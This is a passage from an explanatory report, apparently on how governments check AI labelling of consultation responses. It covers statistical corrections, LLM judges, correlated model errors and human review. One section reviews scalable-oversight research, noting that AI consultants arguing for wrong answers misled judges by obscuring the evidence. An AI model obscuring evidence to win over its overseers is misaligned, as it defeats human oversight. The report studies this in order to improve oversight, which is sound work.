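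DSL first trains a statistical model to predict the label people would give each response, using the AI's label and other information, such as the response's length. If people have labelled the response, DSL subtracts the prediction from their label, divides the difference by the response's chance of being sampled, and adds the result to the prediction. A response with a 1-in-50 chance of being sampled represents 50 responses, so its difference counts 50 times.

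In the running example, a department could sample 200 of the 10,000 responses the tool flagged and 300 of the 40,000 it did not. The AI's own label serves as the prediction here, to keep the arithmetic simple. People would typically find about 41 wrong labels in the first group and seven missed mentions in the second. Each wrong label represents 50 responses and each miss about 133. The corrected total is 10,000 − 2,050 + 933 = 8,883, or 17.8% of the 50,000 responses. The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for PPI with the same number of labels.

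The weights are essential because someone who pooled the 500 labels without them would find 34 more false flags than misses, subtract 6.8 points and report 13.2%. Estimates of a tool's error rates need weights too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that such estimates can be misleading if the labelled items were chosen for convenience and the tool does worse on riskier content. Its remedy is to draw the items for checking with known probabilities and weight them accordingly.

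Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 collections of text, using an older language model and 100 human labels for each. The model was right 78% of the time when identifying misinformation, but its estimate of the share of texts containing it was nine percentage points off. For toxic comments, it was right 57% of the time and its estimate was 35 points off. After DSL's correction, the average error over many repeated samples was almost zero.

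With only 100 labels, any single corrected total could still be several points off. For one collection, about emotions, the uncorrected totals were typically off by 2.9 points and the corrected ones by 3.2. The uncorrected total could also be closer in the consultation example, where the PPI estimate would typically be wrong by about 2.4 points, as much as the uncorrected 20%. The corrected figure would still be more useful, because its margin would show how uncertain it was.

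DSL can also correct comparisons between groups, such as whether tenants mention repairs more often than landlords. Labelling errors can distort these comparisons. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90% of the AI's labels were correct, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true relationship only 40% of the time.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI and DSL on relationships of this kind in four datasets. On average, both came closer to the right answer than expert labels alone, and DSL usually did better than PPI. On one dataset, though, DSL did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. They used at least 200 expert labels in every test because the methods became unstable with fewer. PPI is therefore the safer choice for a department that only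 wants totals and can take a simple random sample.

### Can the choice of model change the conclusion?

Without a correction, the total depends on which model the department uses. A second model that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would put the theme in the example at 15.8%, compared with 20% for the first model. An official who preferred one of these figures could choose the model that produced it and truthfully report that the model was fairly accurate.

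In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with several versions of the instructions for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the AI labels gave a different result from the human labels, either on whether there was a statistically significant difference or on its direction.

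The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. High accuracy did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations of model and instructions had an F1 score of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference 94% of the time, or 70% for the seven best models alone.

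These figures probably overstate how often a consultation report would be seriously wrong. Many of the errors occurred when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can reverse the finding. The models are also older than those now available. But the researchers removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest for a model too.

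PPI and DSL reduce the model's influence on the result, because both methods estimate the figure people would get by labelling every item, whichever model is used. In the example, the corrected estimates from both models would centre on 17.6%. A better model would only narrow the margin of error.

That protection makes real differences between groups harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that DSL and a related method reduced false discoveries to the expected level, but the share of real differences missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. They also found that using 100 human labels alone produced fewer false discoveries than combining them with uncorrected AI labels. Departments that compare groups may therefore need many more human labels than those that only report overall totals. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and instructions before seeing the results,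 and reporting every combination tried.

### What must be true of the human labels?

The corrections make no assumptions about how good the AI is, but they depend heavily on the sample that people label. People must choose it at random, with known probabilities, from the material they want to describe, and every response needs some chance of selection, including those that seem easy. If they label only the first responses to arrive, the correction won't account for a campaign that begins later. If they pick responses that look interesting, nobody can calculate the right weights.

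Error rates from an earlier consultation are a poor substitute for a new sample. In the CAT's blind tests, precision ranged from 0.56 to 0.92 depending on the question, so a correction that worked for one question could badly distort the results for another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of versions of a test for language models. The researchers had a separate set of 288 checked items but did not use it for a prediction-powered correction because they lacked good evidence that its errors matched those in their main data.

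The labelled responses must also be new to the tool, because the correction will probably be too small if developers have already used them to improve the instructions. The department should use one sample for development and draw another for the final estimate.

People should label the sample without seeing the AI's output. If anchoring led reviewers to leave half of the AI's errors in place, the correction in the PPI example would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.2, and the estimate would be 18.8%. This less accurate estimate would look more precise, because the human and AI labels would agree more often and the margin would fall from 2.1 points to about 1.6.

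The human labels must measure what the department wants to know. The methods estimate how many responses these labellers would assign to a theme if they read everything, so any consistent mistake the labellers make will carry over into the corrected total. Chew and Williams (2026) simulated this in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, using 50,000 items, of which two people labelled about a tenth. In a scenario meant to be realistic, a correction that treated their labels as always right gave nearly the right total on average, but its 95% intervals contained the true share only 57% of the time. A second labeller did not solve the problem, because both tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

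The proposed solution is to have an expert decide the correct label for a random part of the human sample, then use those decisions to correct the other human labels before correcting the AI's. In the simulation, experts reviewed about a quarter of the human-labelled items. The intervals then contained the true share 95% of the time, but they were two and a half times as wide, at 6.7 percentage points from end to end.

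The expert can concentrate on items where the two labellers disagree, but must also review some where they agree. Otherwise, nobody would discover the mistakes that both labellers make.

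## Can other AI systems check the analysis?

Each consultation question needs its own sample of human labels, which take staff time to produce, so developers also use AI systems to check the output of other AI systems. An *LLM judge* grades or compares output, for instance by deciding whether two themes make the same point. In a vote, several models do the same task and the majority answer is used. A source checker decides whether a cited passage supports the claim. These checks take little enough staff time to cover the whole output instead of a sample, but the checking models also make mistakes, often the same ones as the model they are checking.

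### How the CAT's judge worked

In its blind test of theme generation, the Department for Transport used a language model to match the CAT's themes with the human ones. The model compared every CAT theme with every human theme, so lists of 12 and 10 themes required 120 decisions. It followed a written rubric and answered yes if both themes expressed the same point. This let the developers rescore the CAT after each change without asking people to match the lists again.

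The judge built on earlier research. Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024), in *MIMDE*, labelled 9,378 pairs of themes by hand and marked 1,254 (13%) as matches. They then tried 17 automatic ways of comparing the pairs. Methods that compare spelling or keywords did badly, because people can make the same point in different words. GPT-4 came closest to the human labels, with an F1 score of 0.81, but the researchers still advised matching themes by hand when an evaluation needs high confidence.

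The Department tested its own judge against human labels and reports a macro F1 of 0.8. The developers reviewed the judge's decisions, changed its instructions and the underlying model, and tested it again. They found yes-or-no answers worked best. They seem to have revised the judge using the same labelled data they scored it on, so it may do somewhat worse on new themes.

### What does an imperfect judge do to the score?

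A macro F1 normally averages the F1 scores for matches and non-matches. Non-matches are easier, since most pairs of themes are plainly about different things, so the judge's score for matches alone was probably below 0.8. If 13% of the pairs were matches, and the judge wrongly matched as many pairs as it missed, a macro F1 of 0.8 would mean that it found only about 65% of the true matches.

Even a judge that scored 0.8 on matches alone could distort the results. On the pairs that Francis and colleagues labelled, such a judge might miss about 250 matches and wrongly report a match for about 250 of the pairs that differ, or 3.1% of them. But the judge compares each human theme with every CAT theme. If the CAT lists 20 themes and none corresponds to a particular human theme, the chance that the judge reports at least one match anyway is 1 − 0.969²⁰, or about 47%.

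The table shows the effect when people list 15 themes (the average in the blind test) and the CAT lists 20. It assumes that each theme the CAT found has one true match.

| Human themes the CAT really found | True recall | Recall the judge would report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 15 | 40% | 64% |
| 10 of 15 | 67% | 75% |
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 81% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 89% |

On these assumptions, the CAT's reported recall of 75% would correspond to a true recall of 67%. The judge's errors would also hide much of any improvement: if a new version of the CAT raised true recall from 67% to 80%, the reported figure would rise by only six points. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes the judge's errors are spread evenly. A judge is more likely to confuse related themes, such as bus fares and rail fares, so fewer human themes would gain a false match.

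*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the results of LLM judges that mark answers as right or wrong. The correction needs both of the judge's error rates, and a single F1 score isn't enough to calculate them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore advises evaluators to publish both rates and to say whether they have corrected the score. It also warns against assuming that a judge errs at the same rates on different models. This warning applies to new versions of the CAT, which may word their themes in ways that make them easier or harder for the judge to match. The Department averaged its blind results over five runs and gave intervals for the variation between runs, but those intervals don't account for mistakes that the judge makes in every run.

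### When does a vote help?

The CAT maps themes by majority vote. Suppose three models each get 10% of the yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, exactly two of them will be wrong 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three 0.1% of the time, so the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three get the same decisions wrong, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than using one model.

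Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A vote among more accurate models may therefore remove a smaller share of their mistakes, although they make fewer to begin with.

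The reliability of a vote on yes-or-no labels depends on how often the models err on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the models decided whether one short text supported a second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people per item.

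The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the figure above 2.6. By a simple calculation with this correlation, a majority vote of the three models in the earlier example would be wrong about 5.6% of the time. The vote would remove almost half of the errors, compared with nearly three-quarters if the errors were unrelated.

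Kohli repeated the test with other texts and tasks, and the nine models together were never worth more than 2.5 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in a test closer to government work. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

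| Task | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one text support another? (Kohli, main test) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question, with other texts (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two AI answers is better? (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

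Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because a department can't tell which model is best until people have labelled a sample. In Kohli's main test, the vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average model, so voting protects a department from relying on a poor one. With a labelled sample, the department can check whether the vote beats the best model on its own material. It can also measure how much the models' errors overlap. Kohli's estimates of this overlap became stable after about 200 items.

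Choosing models from different companies helps only slightly. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. For forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

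People disagreed about many of the items in Kohli's main test, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But the result was similar on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. On those, the nine models were equivalent to 2.7 independent votes.

### Can a model's own probabilities reveal its mistakes?

The CAT's models gave almost certain probabilities even for labels that reviewers considered wrong, so no cut-off could separate the good labels from the bad. The Department for Transport explains that a language model calculates a probability for each token (a small piece of text) it produces, not for the truth of the label. When a prompt asks whether a response mentions a theme, the probability shows how likely the model is to write "True", which may be just as high when the model has misread the response.

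Probabilities were more useful in Santa Clara County's search for racial covenants, where a cut-off removed most of one kind of false alarm. That model had extra training on labelled deeds, which may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, developers need labelled items to check whether a model's probabilities are related to its errors.

Disagreement between models was a better warning sign in Kohli's main test. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Someone who checked every disputed item would have found about 90% of the majority's errors, but would have had to read two-thirds of the material. They would have missed the errors that all nine models shared, and there would have been almost none of these if the models had erred independently.

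### What if models also set the correct answers?

Having models label the reference set is cheap, but it can make a test too easy. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a test in which 59 low-cost models sorted 1,000 short posts about academic research into five categories: praise, criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. The ten best models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of the posts. At 2025 prices, they could label 50,000 posts for $1 to $5.

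Three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, set the reference labels, and Haman kept a post only if all three agreed. This removed ambiguous posts, which would probably have been hard for the cheaper models too. In the half of the test that was balanced across the five categories, the rule removed 18 of 518 posts. Keeping them would have lowered a model's score on that half by less than four percentage points, even if it had mislabelled all 18.

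How the posts were written probably matters more. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them to be hard for a simple classifier but easy for a human to interpret. Real responses to consultations are often less clear. Francis and colleagues asked three crowd workers to label each response to questions like those in a consultation, and all three chose exactly the same themes for only 23% of responses, so a unanimity rule would have discarded the other 77%.

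ContentBench does separate strong models from weak ones. The other half of the test consisted of sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Most of the top ten models recognised at least 99% of these, while a small Llama model that can run on an ordinary computer recognised 4%. But the test can't reveal mistakes that all three reference models make. Haman checked all 1,000 labels, which would catch obvious errors, but a single reviewer who has already seen the labels may be inclined to agree with them.

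Six of the ten best models came from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half of the posts and helped to label all of them. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers serve as the answer key, weaker models score too highly, especially those from the same company, because a mistake counts as correct if both models make it. This could have raised the scores of Google's models, though they may simply have been better at the task. Haman presents the scores as agreement with a documented procedure, not as proof that the models match trained human coders.

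### Can a model check each claim against its source?

Summaries and legal searches often cite the passages they rely on, which makes them easier to check. Suppose a summary says that a residents' group opposed a bus lane because it would remove parking, and cites the group's response. Ordinary software can confirm that any quotation appears in the response. A language model can then judge whether the response supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

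In the main test, Kohli asked models almost the same question, but about short everyday texts instead of government documents. The best model agreed with the human majority on 72% of the items, and on 84% in a repeat with other texts. A checker would probably do better on plain factual claims, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed about. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their errors were reports of a contradiction where most people saw none. In a government report, errors like these would mostly create false alarms for staff to dismiss.

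*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If three checks each pass 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, only 0.1% of false claims will pass all three. If all three checks pass the same false claims, 10% will still get through. Combining different methods, such as matching quotations, recounting the responses and asking a model to read the passage, is therefore better than asking three models the same question.

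Checking claims against their sources can't show what a summary leaves out. If a summary accurately cites ten complaints about parking but ignores a hundred about safety, every claim in it will pass. Claims about the whole collection, such as "most residents objected", also need a reliable count, which no single passage can provide.

### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable AI systems. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers, let strong models argue about them, and measure how often a weaker judge picks the right answer. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, while in a *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer unopposed.

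An official who reads a tool's explanation for a label or a legal finding is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with a consultancy than with a debate. The consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and human judges often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Government tools are not told to defend wrong answers, so these results probably exaggerate the danger for officials.

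Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across all their experiments, 507 participants chose between true and false statements about little-known technologies. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

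Debate therefore helped people, but left them only a little more accurate than guessing between two options. Combining several people's answers after a debate and giving more weight to the confident ones worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same method did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of AI judges, possibly because people's errors overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth about four to six independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models provided.

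Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In another test, a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%, when the copies had to discuss the question and reach a consensus. When they could keep their own answers, a copy that was the only one right gave in more often than a copy that was the only one wrong.

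*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain when debate works for AI judges. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, and a critic agreed or disagreed with each one. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. Neither the strong model nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, which made the comparison with consultancy fairer.

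The researchers tried five combinations of a strong model and a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points, although the gain in one fell to seven points with simpler instructions. The improvement came mostly from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

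Letting the models reply to each other added almost nothing, so a department could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two models work through their disagreements together instead of arguing to win. This outperformed debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did about 3% worse with stronger judges.

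Of the government tasks covered so far, legal searches most resemble these experiments. If STARA reports that a state's law contains a rule, a critic could point to a later section that repeals it, and a lawyer could read that section. Consultation themes are a poorer fit, because a persuasive critic might only move the official from one defensible reading to another.

Before adding a critic, a department could test it on items that people have already labelled. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

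## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

AI checkers miss some errors, and most governments name a person as the final check. According to *Consult*, DSIT's 2025 transparency record for the tool of the same name, civil servants review and critique the tool's analysis and can edit anything they disagree with. The only training the record lists is a statement explaining how the model and the tool work, which users must read first. Teams that analyse a consultation by hand usually get more training, working with the list of themes until everyone understands each theme in the same way.

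In one of DSIT's tests, a senior policy adviser decided the correct themes for each response. Two other advisers who labelled the same responses matched the senior adviser 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Consult. A reviewer could therefore correct some of Consult's labels, but it is less clear whether they would when the screen already shows an answer.

### How long does a review take?

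The Consult application recorded when reviewers opened each response. In the DWP evaluation, half of the reviews took 19 seconds or less, and 78% took less than a minute. In the Scottish evaluation, the median was 23 seconds, and 77% took less than a minute. The slower reviews involved longer answers and more changes, and the Incubator for AI concludes from this that reviewers gave longer and more complex answers the time they needed.

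| Time spent on the response | DWP: average length in words | DWP: average changes | Scotland: average length in words | Scotland: average changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 seconds | 14 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 21 | 0.39 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 20 seconds | 33 | 0.53 | 35 | 0.49 |
| 20 to 30 seconds | 44 | 0.64 | 48 | 0.81 |
| 30 to 40 seconds | 52 | 0.69 | 68 | 0.95 |
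| 40 to 60 seconds | 60 | 0.72 | 90 | 0.95 |
| Over a minute | 70 | 0.72 | 138 | 1.10 |

At 240 words a minute, a 14-word answer takes three and a half seconds to read. Reviewers generally had time to read even the answers they handled fastest, but little time left to compare them with the list of themes. That may be enough for a reviewer who has already seen several hundred answers to the same question and knows the list by heart.

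These figures are weak evidence of careful checking. An answer that makes four points takes longer to read than one that makes a single point, and has more labels to correct, so slow reviews would involve more changes even if reviewers overlooked half of the errors. In the fastest reviews, Scottish reviewers made about 7 changes per 100 answers, while DWP reviewers made about 40. Perhaps the DWP reviewers saw more mistakes that were obvious at a glance.

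The measure of review time is also crude. It records the gap between opening one response and opening the next, so it includes breaks and may miss time a reviewer spent going back to an earlier answer. The DWP averages probably cover both phases of the study, since reviewers in the single-review phase made only 0.36 changes per response overall.

Checking Consult's labels may not be much quicker than labelling from scratch. In DSIT's test, the two advisers each labelled 600 answers and also had to decide whether each answer was relevant and whether it supported the proposal. The work took six hours, which is 36 seconds per answer if that was the time for one adviser, or 18 seconds if it was the total for both. A typical check of Consult's labels took 19 to 23 seconds, and the average must have been higher because a few reviews took much longer. The comparison is rough because the questions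 were different.

### Which labels do reviewers change?

In the single-review phase of the DWP study, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels, nearly three times the 6,498 they removed. The Scottish reviewers added 1,671 and removed 763. The Incubator for AI infers that people include themes more readily than Consult does.

Reviewers may also find it easier to add a label than to remove one, because only removing one requires them to decide that the tool was wrong. The Department for Transport's blind and non-blind tests of the CAT allow a rough comparison. For every 100 labels the CAT assigned in the blind test, people working separately did not assign about 29, and they assigned about eight that the CAT had not. In live consultations, officials who started from the CAT's labels removed about four per 100 and added about seven.

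The number of missing labels is almost the same in both designs, but there are far fewer unwanted labels when people start from the tool's answer. This pattern would be expected if reviewers notice omissions fairly well and let doubtful labels stand. But the two designs used different data and different people, so the gap may have other causes.

The Scottish reviewers did catch one serious kind of mistake. Consult marked 1,086 responses "No reason given", compared with the reviewers' 723. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added the label "Other", roughly 250 responses, they also removed "No reason given". Some of these responses may only have expressed general opposition, but in others Consult had apparently recorded no reason because the reason given was not on its list. Officials who saw only a summary of the totals would not have noticed this, because the label "No reason given"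 suggests that the responses contain nothing to read.

### What did people read for the Water Commission?

Experts spent 22 hours checking the Water Commission's results. At 19 seconds per answer, the median for the DWP reviewers, they could have checked about 4,200 answers in that time, and fewer allowing for the answers that take much longer. The Commission had over 50,000 responses, and a single response could answer dozens of questions.

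Policy experts at the Independent Water Commission read the long submissions individually. For the other responses, the Commission compared Consult's output with that of human reviewers on a sample, and evidently did not try to check everything. It separately considered campaign material that didn't fit the questionnaire, including a survey of 3,176 "ocean activists".

*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives no breakdown of the 22 hours. These may be the hours two groups of experts spent on the evaluation sample. If both groups read the same answers at 19 seconds each, the sample contained at most about 2,100 answers. Spread evenly over 20 questions, that is about 100 per question, which is enough to reveal a badly misapplied common theme but too few to rank themes with similar counts.

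So 22 hours could be a reasonable amount of checking if the experts drew the sample at random. But the phrase "check the results" is misleading, because readers could easily think experts had checked all of them. For comparison, the DWP evaluation involved nearly 105,000 reviews, counting both reviews when two people checked the same response. At 19 seconds each, those reviews would have taken about 550 hours.

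### Why do people accept wrong answers?

*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows the system's wrong advice, for example by leaving an incorrect theme ticked. In an error of omission, they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example by missing a comment about road safety when no box for safety was ticked.

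Reviewers find it harder to stay alert as a tool improves. Suppose a tool mislabels 10% of responses and reviewers correct half of its mistakes, which lowers the error rate to 5%. A later version mislabels 2%. The reviewers have got used to it being right and now correct one mistake in ten. The final error rate of 1.8% is much lower than before, but the reviewers' corrections reduced it by only 0.2 percentage points, and they spent just as long on the work.

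In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions based solely on automation, some emphasise that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them depend on the assumption that "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making", but Green argues that most research contradicts this.

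Green also argues that overseeing an algorithm can be harder than making the decision alone, because the official must both understand the case and judge when to trust the algorithm, which takes some knowledge of where it tends to go wrong. Green said in 2025 that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, in *Green*), which leaves little time for that judgement.

Green also argues that if people can't do the checking a policy assigns to them, the policy makes a faulty tool look safe and helps an agency justify adopting it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the official who approved the result. Green proposes making the institution responsible instead. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to test whether its staff can oversee it, and afterwards it would have to record how often they override it.

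### How far does the argument apply to consultations?

Green discusses evidence against the general pattern. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored the risk to a child when someone reported a concern. The tool sometimes showed wrong scores, and staff overrode many of them. They could compare the score with the caller's account, so a wrong one could look out of place.

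Reviewers of consultation responses are in an even better position, because they have everything the tool had. The whole answer is on the screen and is usually short. They need no knowledge of the model to see that an answer never mentions cost. DWP reviewers changed the labels on 27% of responses in the single-review phase, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw.

The consequences of errors also differ. Many of the algorithms that worry Green affect decisions about individuals, such as whether to investigate a family. One wrong label in a consultation harms nobody directly and matters only if similar mistakes add up. This weakens the case for checking every response, since checking a sample can find such mistakes.

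Green's argument still applies to how governments describe the checking. A high rate of changes shows that reviewers are active, but not what share of the errors they catch. If they altered 27% of responses, they may have done very well if 30% contained mistakes, but they left many in place if 50% did. A record of overrides, which Green recommends keeping, has the same limitation, because a lack of overrides could mean either that the tool is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading.

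### Drafts are harder to check than labels

A reviewer can check a theme label by reading only the response it was applied to, but to check a report written by AI, they may have to find and read all of its sources, some of which may not exist.

One small study compared two researchers who reviewed the evidence on the same topic, one using AI tools, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 2, Elicit and Consensus, and the other working without AI. BR-UK's *Using AI in Research Reviews*, which attributes the study to the Behavioural Insights Team, reports that the AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall and 56% less for the analysis. The two reviews were of similar quality, though a person needed to check the AI's drafts.

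*AI assisted vs human only evidence review*, which appears to describe the same comparison, mentions "occasional, peculiar hallucinations" (claims the AI made up). The reviews looked at how new technology affects growth and productivity, and two of three conclusions were thematically similar. With one researcher on each side, nobody can tell whether the differences came from the AI or the researchers. The researchers call the comparison effectively a case study and say the results don't generalise.

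The models are also several generations old, and current ones probably invent less, but the remaining errors are no easier to find. A reader who has checked 50 genuine references is likely to check the next one less carefully. Ordinary software can look up every reference and quotation more reliably, leaving people to decide whether each source supports the claim.

The time saved depends on how much of this work remains. If the AI cut analysis time by 56% and left every other stage unchanged, analysis must have made up about two-fifths of the original work. An agency that assumed the whole job would take 56% less time would expect more than twice the actual saving.

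### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct protection against anchoring is to hide the AI's labels until the reviewer has chosen their own. The application can then show the reviewer both sets before they make a final decision. This leaves a record of the reviewer's first labels, the AI's labels and the final labels for each response. A department could count how often reviewers moved towards the AI's labels, and ask an expert whether those changes were improvements.

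The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. The researchers who labelled transport strategy responses agreed far more closely when one checked the other's labels than when they worked separately. Najera and colleagues kept their human reader's first answers, and without these they could not have counted how often the reader adopted a model's reading. Neither study established which answers were right.

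Labelling first takes more time, but probably less than departments might fear. In the first phase of the DWP study, two people reviewed each of 17,000 responses, for a total of 34,000 reviews. These would take about 180 hours at 19 seconds each, or 340 hours at 36 seconds, the slower estimate for labelling from scratch. Divided among 125 reviewers, the extra 160 hours is about an hour and a quarter each. The Incubator for AI would then have had a blind comparison between Consult and trained people on a larger scale than either British tool has had.

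A department doesn't need to do this for every response. Labelling 500 responses to one question, at 36 seconds each, would take a reviewer five hours. The department could also use those labels to correct the totals, as long as it uses the reviewer's first answers.

### Linking each claim to its passage

A reviewer can check a claim faster if the tool marks the words it relied on, and this saves more time on longer texts. Most DWP answers were a few dozen words long, and highlighting part of a 40-word answer saves almost no time. A 40-page submission with 400 words on a page takes over an hour to read, but a reviewer can compare one marked paragraph with one claim in under a minute.

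The quoted passage is more useful than the tool's explanation because it lets reviewers form their own view of the evidence. Consult gives a reason for each theme it assigns, and the Incubator for AI reports that some of the Scottish reviewers wanted to know why it had matched certain responses to a theme. But a model can write a plausible reason for a wrong label. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not make people better at telling true statements from false ones.

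Links let researchers recheck STARA's "yes" answers on unemployment law, but its "no" answers came with no passage to read. Links can also lead reviewers to miss relevant text elsewhere in a document. Suppose a company supports a charge on page 3 but adds on page 30 that it should apply only to new customers. The claim that the company supports the charge is incomplete, but it will look correct to a reviewer who reads only the linked passage on page 3.

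Neither the Scottish nor the DWP study compared reviewers with and without links, so the size of the benefit for consultation work is unknown. Researchers could easily measure it by giving half of the reviewers the marked passages and comparing how many of a known set of errors each group found.

### Planting known errors

A department can find out what share of errors its reviewers catch by deliberately putting wrong labels into the queue, so that it knows where some of the errors are. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice them.

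If a department plants 60 errors among several thousand responses and reviewers correct 36, the reviewers' catch rate is 60%. If they also correct 90 of the tool's real errors, the tool probably made about 150 (90 ÷ 0.6), of which about 60 remain. With only 60 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 71%, so between 36 and 100 real errors could remain. Quadrupling the number of planted errors would roughly halve the uncertainty about the catch rate.

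Planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones. If someone attaches a theme about parking to an answer about nurses' pay, every reviewer will notice, and the department will overestimate how many real errors they catch. The best errors to plant are the tool's own mistakes. A department that has already labelled a sample blind can take responses the tool got wrong and show them, with the tool's original labels, to reviewers who haven't seen them. Some should have a missing label, because reviewers seem to treat omissions and wrong labels differently.

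Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert by giving them more to find. Staff should know that the queue contains planted errors, and the department must restore the right labels before counting. The Scottish and DWP evaluations planted no errors, so their detailed records of time and changes can't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

### Directing reviewers to likely errors

The Scottish reviewers told the Incubator for AI that they would prefer not to check every response, but they were uneasy about results that no person had checked. The errors they corrected were concentrated in a few places, which suggests that reviewers could check only some of the responses.

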